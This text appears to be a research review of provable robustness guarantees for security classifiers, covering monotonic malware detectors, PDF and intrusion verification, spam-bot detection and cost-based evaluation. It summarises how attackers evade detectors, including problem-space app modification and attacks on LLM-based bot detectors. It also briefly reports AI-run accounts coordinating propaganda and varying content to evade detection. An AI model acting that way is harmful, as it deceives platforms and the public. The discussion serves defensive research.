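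Attackers who make only the changes that Incer and colleagues consider easy cannot make the monotonic detector miss malware it would otherwise catch. It therefore catches more malware than the ordinary detector once attackers have disguised 17% of the malware that the ordinary one would catch.

Monotonicity did not prevent drift. Without retraining, a monotonic detector's detection rate fell from 57% to 44% between March 2013 and June 2014, while an ordinary detector's fell from 68% to 47%. By the end, both also flagged about four or more times as many harmless programs as at the start.

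### Non-negative networks for programs and emails

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) applied non-negative weights to MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program. They trained it on two million files. The non-negative weights lowered its accuracy without an attack from 94.1% to 89.4%, mostly because it missed more malware. When they added content to 1,000 malicious files, 95.4% evaded the ordinary network and 0.6% evaded the non-negative one.

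In theory, adding content to a file should not have let it evade detection. But MalConv fills the space after a short file with a special padding value, which the network had learned to treat as slightly suspicious. The added content replaced some of this padding, so it removed suspicious input as well as adding harmless input. Fleshman and colleagues propose fixing this by forcing the network to represent padding as zeros.

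They also trained two email spam filters on the 10,000 most common words in collections from 2006 and 2007. Adding a few well-chosen words to each spam message got every message past the ordinary filters. Non-negative weights prevent any added word from lowering the spam score, but they reduced accuracy from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 emails and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 emails. The published precision and recall imply that the ordinary filter flagged 5% of the genuine emails from 2006 and the non-negative filter flagged about 15%, a rate few people would accept.

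The loss is large because words typical of genuine email can no longer lower a message's spam score. A long email from a colleague that contains several suspicious words scores at least as high as a short message with the same suspicious words.

### The features have to be monotonic too

A monotonic classifier protects against added content only if adding content never lowers a feature. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state this condition precisely. Write P ⪯ P′ if an attacker can turn program P into P′, φ(P) for the program's features and f for the classifier. If

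P ⪯ P′ ⇒ φ(P) ≤ φ(P′)

and f is monotonically increasing, then f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), so no available change can make detected malware look benign.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitable features. For labels, the robust detector's output can serve as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. No available change turns a 1 into a 0, so the feature is monotonic, and so is a classifier that returns it. Monotonicity therefore excludes no robust detector in principle, but the converse doesn't help an engineer find the right features.

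Proportions are a common type of feature that fails the condition. If 10% of a program's text consists of the letter "e", adding other text lowers that share, even though the attacker has removed nothing. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automated attacks on 200 detected malware samples, using a standard set of several thousand features that includes such proportions. A monotonic network resisted the attacks for only 71.5% of the samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

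They then chose 40 features by hand that are hard for an attacker to lower. With these features, the attacks never succeeded against monotonic models, but requiring monotonicity lowered the AUC of boosted trees from 92.3% to 76.2% and that of a neural network from 89.9% to 69.0%. An ordinary random forest with the same features had an AUC of 94.6% and resisted the attacks for 98.5% of the samples. Careful choice of features thus provided most of the robustness that these tests could measure. However, the random forest has no guarantee, and a better attack might defeat it more often.

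Their other method, ERDALT, learns suitable features from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent one, the count of the original falls and the count of the replacement rises, but their sum stays the same, so ERDALT can use the sum as a feature. ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted the attacks for 96.0% of the samples. Its guarantee applies only if the training examples include every kind of change an attacker can make, and a defender can rarely know whether they do.

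### Android apps

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reduced the drawbacks of monotonicity by restricting a smaller part of the network. Its detector, MalSets, takes lists of text features extracted from an Android app, such as the permissions the app requests and the system functions it calls. A network turns each feature into a list of 200 numbers, and MalSets keeps the largest value in each position.

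For example, with lists of only two numbers, a permission to send text messages might give (0.9, 0.1) and a map function (0.2, 0.7). The combined list is (0.9, 0.7). Adding another feature can only raise these values or leave them unchanged. The final layer has non-negative weights, so the score cannot fall either. An ordinary network adds the contributions of all features, some of them negative, so enough harmless features can cancel the 0.9.

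The part of MalSets that evaluates each feature can have weights of either sign. It takes features as text, so it can evaluate ones that did not exist during training. This matters because 85% of the distinct features in the test period did not occur in the training year.

Herzog and colleagues tested detectors on Google Play apps from July 2022 to December 2024, after training on apps from 2021. They updated every detector each month with 400 newly labelled apps. About one app in ten was malware. The table gives F1 scores without an attack:

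| Detector | Ordinary | Monotonic | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Fully connected network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

None of the five attacks succeeded against a monotonic detector. The strongest attack, which used full knowledge of the model, succeeded for at least 95.7% of the malware caught by each published ordinary detector except one, where it succeeded for 64.4%.

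Some of the accuracy lost to monotonicity is unavoidable. If a benign app contains all the features of a malicious app, a monotonic detector must score it at least as high, so it can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affects 32% of the malware when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 features, but 3% when it uses every available feature. More detailed features can therefore reduce the loss.

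Fleshman and colleagues had argued that a network is protected if the weights and inputs of its last layer are non-negative. But Herzog and colleagues built a network that meets this condition, and the strongest attack still succeeded every time. Added features can lower the values that reach the last layer. MalConv probably avoided this problem because it, too, keeps the largest values it finds across a file.

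Monthly updates helped only some of the ordinary detectors. When attackers modified all malware and the modified apps entered the monthly training data, eight of the eleven published ordinary detectors had F1 scores below 10. The ordinary version of MalSets fell only from 48.1 to 36.7, or to 30.3 if the attackers also tried to avoid selection for human labelling. The monotonic version stayed at 38.4. Monotonicity thus lowered MalSets' score by 9.7 points without attacks and raised it by 1.7 to 8.1 points when attackers modified all malware. Boosted trees benefited more from monotonicity, since the ordinary version fell to 9.1 while the monotonic one stayed at 23.9. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on how well the ordinary detector learns from the modified apps.

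MalSets is monotonic by design, so its guarantee still holds after each monthly update without a new proof, which the detectors of Chen and colleagues would need.

The same idea works for detectors that watch a program while it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* describes networks whose estimated probability of malware never falls as new lines are added to the program's activity log. Harmless activity therefore cannot hide earlier malicious activity, and a detector can raise an alarm immediately because later events will not reverse it.

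### Monotonic models in an antivirus program

A defender can use an ordinary detector and a monotonic one together. Incer and colleagues flagged a program if either detector did, and kept the combined false positive rate near 1% by making each detector flag fewer programs. In one test, the monotonic detector caught 56% of the malware and the ordinary one 69%, while the combination caught 73% with a false positive rate of 1.1%. The guarantee covers only the 56% that the monotonic detector caught, and attackers may be able to disguise the other 17%. An ordinary detector tested on the same programs caught 74%, so the guarantee for more than half of the malware reduced detection by only about one percentage point.

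In late 2018, Microsoft added a monotonic model to the cloud service behind its antivirus program, Defender, and in 2019 it reported running three. Microsoft runs them alongside ordinary models because they detect less malware overall. One of the three protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught. This figure shows that the models were useful outside the laboratory, but it can't be converted to a detection rate without the total number of attacks.

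The whole system does not necessarily have the same guarantee as its monotonic models. Microsoft combines its models in a stacked ensemble, in which another model weighs their outputs. Adding harmless content to a file does not lower a monotonic model's score, but it may lower an ordinary model's score and therefore the combined score. The system has the guarantee only if a monotonic model can block a file on its own, and Microsoft does not specify whether it can.

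Incer and colleagues count a digital signature from a trusted company in a program's favour, because malware authors would find one hard to get. But Microsoft's monotonic models ignore signatures, because criminals have obtained valid certificates by impersonating registered businesses. The ransomware LockerGoga, for example, carried a valid signature. Incer and colleagues' list of well-known signers would exclude a certificate issued to an unknown business, but not one stolen from a company on the list.

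### PDF files

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes neural networks with robustness proofs for individual PDF files. A PDF has a tree structure, and the features record which of 3,514 paths through the tree are present. The proofs cover insertions or deletions within a certain number of the 42 main branches. Even a change to one branch can be large, because inserting any number of pages affects only one branch.

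The networks have two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. Training minimises the sum of the ordinary error and the worst error that a verifier cannot rule out for the allowed changes to each training file. The table shows the verified-robust accuracy, here the share of 3,416 malicious test files that the verifier certified:

| Allowed change | Ordinary network | Trained for changes to one branch | Also trained for insertions anywhere | Monotonic trees |
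|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete within one branch | 90.3% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 7.7% |
| Insert within one branch | 0% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Delete within two branches | 49.8% | 85.3% | 58.6% | 0% |
| Insert within 41 branches | 0% | 0% | 89.0% | 99.0% |
| Insert within all 42 branches | 0% | 0% | 89.0% | 99.0% |
| False positive rate | 0.07% | 0.56% | 1.89% | 1.78% |

The paper's main result is for the network trained for changes to one branch, which has an average verified-robust accuracy of 92.27% and an ordinary accuracy of 99.74%. The 92.27% is the average of the first three rows, and including the two rows for larger insertions would lower it to 55.4%. A zero means that the verifier certified no file, though an attacker may still be unable to disguise some of them.

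Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, but false positives rose eightfold, from about 2 to about 15 of the 2,698 benign test files. A service that scans a million benign PDFs a day would wrongly flag about 4,900 more of them.

The networks' guarantees are local because each proof covers only changes to one test file. The monotonic trees satisfy a global property, since adding paths to any file can never lower its score. They do very well against insertions but offer little protection against deletions, because deleting paths can lower the score. A defender who expects both kinds of change might prefer the network trained for both, despite its weaker, local guarantee.

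The monotonic trees were 99% accurate on these PDFs, whereas the monotonic detector for Windows programs detected only 62% of the malware. The PDF collection is much smaller and probably much easier to classify, so its results are weak evidence of how much guarantees reduce accuracy on current malware.

### Network intrusion

Intrusion detectors often classify flows, which are records of the packets exchanged in one connection. Attackers can raise or lower many properties of a flow, for instance by sending packets faster or slower. Monotonicity is therefore less suitable for intrusion detection than for malware detection.

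Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, instead describe regions of the input space where the correct label is clear. For scans by the tool nmap, which looks for open services on a network, their rule has the form

for all x: the flow follows the previous one closely, and its first three packets have typical sizes ⇒ label(x) = malicious.

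The rule applies to every possible flow in the region, not only to neighbours of recorded ones, but it gives no guarantee for flows outside the region. It concerns one input at a time, so the verifier, Marabou, needs only one copy of the network. Unlike monotonicity, the rule also requires a particular label, which is correct if the experts have described the region accurately.

Before special training, the network satisfied none of the nmap rules. Flood and colleagues searched the regions for flows the network misclassified and added them to the training data. The final network satisfied the specification and classified basic nmap traffic perfectly. They report that their verified models generalised to other datasets and other kinds of attack 40% better than a comparable leading model. In this case the guarantee did not reduce detection, probably because the rules supplied knowledge that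 the training data lacked.

Writing the rules took much more effort than choosing a direction for each feature. Some rules needed more than 40 rounds in which the verifier found a counterexample, a person judged it impossible in real traffic, and the team rewrote the rule. The number of cases was also an obstacle, since ten packets that can each travel in either direction give the verifier 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases to check. Flood and colleagues reduced this to 16 checks by considering only four common patterns, which cover about 60% of the malicious training data.

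Other recent guarantees for intrusion detection apply only near recorded flows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested tree ensembles and neural networks on one traffic dataset.

An exact search showed that a random forest would still detect at least 98.8% of malicious flows, and XGBoost at least 99.3%, under any change within a box around each flow. An attack on a convolutional neural network cut its detection rate to between 7.1% and 31.5%, depending on the random starting point of training.

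*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives certificates for a detector based on a language model. They cover only changes to features an attacker can directly control, up to a Euclidean length of 0.05 or 0.15. The attacker in the study can change each of 16 such features by 0.05, which gives a length of 0.05 · √16 = 0.20, so even the larger certificate does not cover the whole attack.

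*Verifying the robustness of machine learning based intrusion detection against adversarial perturbation* (Nowroozi, Taheri and colleagues) uses interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of feature values through a network layer by layer to bound its output.

### Credit, payments and phishing

Athavale and colleagues proved a global guarantee for a small credit-risk network that covers slight changes to any application the network classifies with more than 75% confidence. The global guarantee for monotonic boosted trees that predict credit default instead covers any increase in a chosen feature while the others stay the same. These trees lost less than 1% of their AUC on average.

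In *Verifiably Robust Machine Learning for Security*, Chen (2019) lists phishing and online fraud among the tasks where machine learning is vulnerable to evasion, but gives no guarantee for either.

Payment records seem well suited to global properties because their features have clear meanings. If a detector's score never falls as the amount rises, a fraudster who changes only the amount must steal less per payment to lower the score. The fraudster could split a large sum into several payments, so the score should also never fall as the number of recent payments rises. But splitting lowers the amount and raises the number of payments, so the defender would need a further property that covers both changes together.

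Phishing pages are more like malware. Herzog and colleagues cite an attack that defeated the phishing detector then used in Chrome by adding features associated with harmless pages. A monotonic detector would resist such additions. It could still use hard-to-fake evidence that a page is genuine, just as Incer and colleagues used trusted signatures.

### Which tasks suit global properties

How the defender obtains the guarantee matters more than the number of features. Incer and colleagues could enforce monotonicity in about 100,000 features because their trees are monotonic by design. A solver, by contrast, has to search for violations, so a small set of features, like the 15 for Twitter accounts, is an advantage.

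A defender must also be able to reason about the meaning of each feature separately. Flood and colleagues avoided features such as average packet size, which depend on other features in ways their specification language cannot easily express. Incer and colleagues dropped sequences of system calls because an attacker can disrupt them by inserting calls that do nothing.

The most important requirement is that some changes are clearly harder for the attacker than others. If a feature is easy to raise and hard to lower, monotonicity prevents the attacker from evading detection by raising it, while the detector can still use the feature. If it is easy to change in both directions, as with the share of tweets that contain links, the defender has to limit the feature's total influence instead. If nearly all informative features are easy to change in both directions, any strong global guarantee will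 make the detector miss many attacks or raise many false alarms.

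## Does a proof about features stop a real attacker?

A proof about features rules out some ways of evading a detector and leaves others open. An attacker may make changes that the property doesn't cover, or the program that computes the features may compute them incorrectly. The defender's beliefs about costs may become outdated. The guarantee also does little about spam that the detector never flagged, and it cannot keep false labels out of the training data.

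### Changes outside the property

The high-confidence property of Chen and colleagues covers a spammer who changes any one low-cost feature, but not several at once. Real attackers have no reason to stay within that limit, because a single action often changes many features.

A single action by an attacker can change many features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues showed this with Android malware in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). They used a program to insert working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Code chosen to add one harmless-looking feature needs supporting code to work, and this changes other features, which they call side-effect features. Evading a hardened detector took more than 50 feature changes on average, but the program usually modified an app in less than 100 seconds. Properties such as stability count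 the features changed rather than the actions an attacker must take.

A defender can respond by choosing a property that covers a whole kind of action. Monotonicity, for example, covers adding any number of features. The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues only adds code, so if adding code never lowers a feature's value, the attack could not evade a detector that is monotonic in every feature it uses. They consider monotonic detectors promising, but object that someone has to select the features by hand and that the detectors miss more malware.

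Coordination between accounts is harder to cover because the properties for spam accounts compare two versions of one account, while a campaign may consist of thousands of accounts that each look unremarkable. According to USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), even simple AI agents can coordinate such a campaign without human direction. To state a property about groups, a defender would first need a detector that takes groups as input.

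### When the features misdescribe the object

Let φ be the program that turns a real object z, such as an account or an app, into a list of features. The detector's score is then F(φ(z)), but the proof concerns only F. When an attacker turns z into z′, the features become

φ(z′) = φ(z) + δ + η,

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η contains the side effects.

A theorem by Pierazzi and colleagues states that an attacker can evade the detector with a real object only if some permitted change to the features would also evade it. A proof that no permitted feature change evades the detector therefore rules out real attacks too. The proof may also cover combinations of features that no real object has, which makes the requirement stricter than necessary but does not weaken the protection. The argument fails if the side effects of modifying a real object alter a feature that the property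 assumes is fixed.

A proof about features is also of little use if φ extracts them incorrectly. Suppose 70% of a spammer's tweets contain links, but a faulty link counter gives the share as 10%. The proof correctly describes how the detector treats accounts with a true share of 10%, but the spammer's account isn't one of them. PDF files carry a similar risk. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* notes that PDF readers often open files that break the format's rules, so a detector that follows the rules may extract a different structure from the one the victim's software uses.

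In the Android attack, the detector's features accurately described what an app contains rather than what it does. The detector therefore counted the inserted code even though it never ran.

Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the two detectors they tested. One was DREBIN, a linear classifier, and the other was a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. DREBIN flagged 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), and the hardened version flagged 4,108 (69%). For both detectors, the researchers produced a version of every flagged app that evaded detection, except where their software crashed.

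This result shows that the number of features an attacker must change can be a very poor measure of the attacker's effort. It is not evidence against verification, because the hardened detector had no proven property.

Retraining on altered feature lists has the same difficulty. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger (2022) compared Android detectors retrained on altered feature lists with detectors retrained on altered apps. Training on feature lists gave little or no protection against attacks with real apps, while training on one kind of real attack sometimes helped against others. A proof has an advantage over retraining because it covers every feature list the property permits, rather than only a sample.

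Defenders can also choose features that respond in known ways to real changes. In the PDF study, inserting any content under the branch for pages can switch on at most 1,195 features and cannot switch any off, so a verifier can check every combination. An older PDF detector used counts, such as the number of pages, which the same insertion could raise almost without limit.

### When the costs change

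Chen and colleagues based their properties on what spammers found expensive in 2021 or earlier. They listed the similarity between an account's tweets as a high-cost feature, which made sense when spammers had to rewrite each message by hand. Language models have since made varied content much cheaper. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that AI-run accounts can vary their wording and posting times to evade detectors that look for suspicious similarity. Tweet similarity is therefore probably a low-cost feature now.

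Such content appears to be cheap to produce. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated personas. The co-founder of an AI advertising company estimated that each post cost $1 to $3 and that one person could easily do the work.

Follower counts have become a weaker signal too. Some of the accounts in that report had more than 35,000 followers. NTV's *X'te "bot sürüsü" tespit edildi* (2026), a Turkish news report, describes fox8, a network of more than a thousand AI-run accounts that researchers found on X in 2023. The accounts quickly gained many followers, and Botometer, a well-known bot detector, could not distinguish them from people. Spammers can also buy accounts that already have followers. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that sells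 TikTok accounts with 1,000 followers.

Bots may also learn to imitate human patterns of who follows whom, which a defender might use to detect them. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated AI-run accounts with human-like follow networks and found that detectors based on text or on networks became much less accurate. The test had only 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans, so it is weak evidence about a real platform.

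Account age has probably kept more of its value, because a language model cannot make an account older than it is. But it can keep thousands of accounts active while they age, which once took many hours of human work. A spammer can also buy old accounts.

An outdated property can do more harm than having none. Suppose that new bots typically have 5,000 followers while most genuine users have 200. A detector whose bot score must never rise with followers cannot treat a high follower count as suspicious, even after retraining on thousands of the new bots. It has to recognise them by other features until the defender removes the requirement.

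Defenders of written properties can answer that they are at least easy to review. If followers become cheap to buy, someone can find the assumption about them and change it. An ordinary detector may have learned the same assumption from old data without anyone knowing, though it can also unlearn it from new data even if no one notices the problem.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, trained a detector for AI-run accounts on profile data, activity patterns and estimates of whether a language model wrote the tweets. It was 98.46% and 97.50% accurate on two collections, one of which contains the fox8 accounts. These figures are probably too optimistic for current bots. The human accounts in the fox8 collection came from older datasets, so the detector may partly have learned differences between years. Researchers also found the fox8 accounts because some had posted ChatGPT's refusal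 messages by mistake, so the data would not include accounts run by more careful operators.

Deliberate attacks can undo such gains. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein (2026) reduced the accuracy of bot detectors based on language models by up to 48%. In tests, a combination of several models was still 86% accurate under strong attacks that adapted to it, but these tests do not guarantee that accuracy.

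### Spam that was never flagged

High confidence and redundancy protect only accounts that the detector already considers malicious with a probability of at least 98%. The detector with all five properties missed 18.4% of the spam accounts in the test set, so a spammer with one of those profiles has nothing to evade. If someone picked ten spam accounts from the test set at random, the chance that the detector would miss at least one is

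1 − 0.816¹⁰ ≈ 87%.

For the ordinary detector, which missed 13.0%, it is about 75%. The guarantees therefore make it slightly easier to find a profile that works without changes, and a spammer can copy that profile many times.

Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged accounts reached the 98% confidence threshold. The classifier detects 81.6% of spam accounts, so the high-confidence property can cover at most that share. If only half of the detected accounts reached the threshold, it would cover about 41% of all spam accounts.

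In malware detection, monotonicity gives no protection when an attacker adds a little malicious code to a harmless app, because the app's score may start far below the threshold and stay there. Pierazzi and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether this attack would defeat monotonic detectors.

Rules like those of Flood and colleagues for network scans do prevent missed detections, but only for behaviour that experts can describe in advance.

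### Corrupted training data

The verifier checks the detector after training, so false labels in the training data cannot invalidate a proved property, though they can still make the detector useless.

Monotonicity can spread the effect of a false label. Suppose an attacker gets spam accounts that are 40 days old, have 120 followers and put links in 70% of their tweets labelled as benign in the training data. If the detector learns to give such an account a score below zero, it must also give a score below zero to every otherwise identical account that is older, has more followers and posts a smaller share of links. A few false labels may therefore have little effect, because fitting them would force the detector to misclassify many correctly labelled spam accounts. With enough false labels, the detector could classify all of these accounts as benign.

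The constants in a property may also depend on the data. If the defender computes the standard deviations used in the small-neighbourhood property from the training set, an attacker could inflate the one for follower count by adding a few accounts with enormous followings to that set. The detector would then have to rely less on follower count.

Chen and colleagues did not test poisoned data, so the size of these effects is unknown. Frequent retraining doesn't solve the problem, since each update gives an attacker another chance to influence the data. Monotonic MalSets performed well when modified malware entered its monthly training data, but that result doesn't show a monotonic detector would withstand false labels.

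### Measurements of attacker effort

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* provides the most direct measurements. Its main network has local guarantees for insertions or deletions within one branch of a PDF. The researchers attacked the network without that restriction to test whether blocking simple changes also makes complicated ones harder, and compared it with 12 other detectors.

Two of the attacks used full knowledge of the network but altered only features, so they did not produce working files. The evolutionary attacks changed real PDFs at random, kept the most promising versions and ran them to check that they were still malicious. The adaptive version targeted the properties the network had been trained to satisfy. Reverse mimicry added malicious content to a harmless PDF.

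| Attack | Result for the verified network |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge, features only | Robust accuracy 7% higher than for any other detector |
| Evolutionary | Up to 3.6 times the feature distance and 21 times as many file changes |
| Adaptive evolutionary | Up to 10 times the feature distance and 3.7 times as many file changes |
| Reverse mimicry | Robust accuracy 2% higher than for the best other detector |

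The guarantees made the attacks harder even when they used changes the guarantees didn't cover. But evasion took 21 times as many file changes under the original attack and only 3.7 times as many when the attack targeted the properties, so an attacker who knows the properties can remove much of the added difficulty. The small gain against reverse mimicry fits the earlier point about malicious items that start out looking harmless.

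The two evolutionary attacks also rank in opposite order by feature distance and by number of file changes, which is further evidence that distance is a poor measure of effort. The number of changes is a better measure, but a program makes them automatically, so making 21 times as many might take an attacker only some extra computing time.

The experiments with non-negative malware networks and cost-aware tree ensembles measured success rates or relied on assumed costs. None of these studies measured what a real spammer or malware author paid.

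### Guarantees, retraining and account checks

A good argument for global properties is that they can make evasion more expensive. Once a spammer learns that a certain change to a timeline defeats the detector, a program can apply it to a thousand accounts for free. If a property blocks all such changes and the spammer has to acquire older accounts or more followers instead, the spammer must pay for each account. Retraining can also block the trick, but only after someone has used it, and the retrained detector may have a different weakness. The PDF study cites earlier attempts in which retraining malware detectors on evasive samples greatly increased false alarms.

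The argument that a proof about features stops real attackers depends on the property covering the easy changes that spammers actually make. This is doubtful for the 2021 spam detector, because padding a timeline changes more features than its strongest guarantees allow. The argument is stronger for monotonic malware detectors, if their features are suitable.

Advocates of frequent retraining can point to how fast the costs have changed. A platform that enforces the five properties catches 5.4 percentage points less spam even when nobody tries to evade it, and those properties may rest on assumptions that are no longer true. Schroeder and colleagues describe defence as a continuing arms race in which defenders try to make attacks more expensive and more likely to be discovered. They recommend constant monitoring for coordinated behaviour, with detectors that keep changing.

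Platforms can also raise the price of each account directly. University of Cambridge researchers analyzed a year of data from hundreds of platforms and found that a code to verify a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. They attribute high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. This cost applies to every new account, including those a detector would miss.

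Such checks have weaknesses too. On many platforms, a spammer can register an account in a country where registration is cheap and use it elsewhere. The shop that DomainTools describes also sells accounts that have already passed China's identity check. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X added a further check in October 2026 to test whether a human runs a suspect profile.

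Rate limits instead reduce the harm from undetected accounts. If a platform allowed 50 tweets a day, adding the 600 harmless tweets from the earlier example would take 12 days instead of minutes. Features based on the number of tweets would become harder to change, though the limit would also inconvenience some genuine users.

A platform can combine these defences by retraining a detector every month under the same properties and asking flagged users to pass a check instead of suspending them. A 2.4% false positive rate is much easier to accept if a genuine user loses a minute rather than an account. The platform still has to decide whether the guarantees are worth the loss in detection once the other defences are in place.

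### What evidence would decide the question?

The number of suspended accounts doesn't show whether a proof about features stops a real attacker. LB.ua's *Ілон Маск назвав Росію головним спонсором маніпуляцій в мережі X* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian, says X suspended 800 million accounts in a year. Straight Arrow's *Bots took over the internet* describes a separate removal of about 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply automatically, which the bot researcher Filippo Menczer called "a tiny drop in the ocean". A large total may mean that detection is good or that replacing accounts is cheap, and neither figure includes the spam that got through.

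A platform could start by searching its own records for spammers who got past the detector after earlier accounts had failed, and listing which features they changed. If most of them changed only features that a proposed property covers, the property would probably have helped. If they usually changed many features at once or bought better accounts, it would have helped much less. However, spammers might respond differently to a new detector than they did to the old one.

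A field trial would be stronger evidence. The platform could use a detector with proved properties in some regions and an ordinary one in others, retrain both on the same schedule and set them to the same false positive rate. Account checks and rate limits would have to be the same in all regions. Assigning accounts to detectors at random would work less well, because spammers could register many accounts and keep those assigned to the weaker detector. Spammers might still move between regions, so the platform would need to track such moves.

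The most useful measure would be the spammer's cost per delivered message:

(price of the account + cost of changing its features) / messages delivered before removal.

If an account costs $0.10 and delivers 100 messages, each message costs a tenth of a cent. If the guarantees force the spammer to buy a $17 account that delivers the same number, each message costs 17 cents. But if the spammer finds a cheap change that the properties don't cover, the cost stays near a tenth of a cent, and the platform has given up some detection performance without any benefit.

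The trial would have to run for several rounds of retraining to give spammers time to adapt. If the case for global properties is right, the cost per message should rise under the proved detector and stay high between updates, and spammers should spend more on old accounts or followers. If frequent retraining is enough, the ordinary detector should keep the cost at least as high as the proved detector does, while catching more spam.
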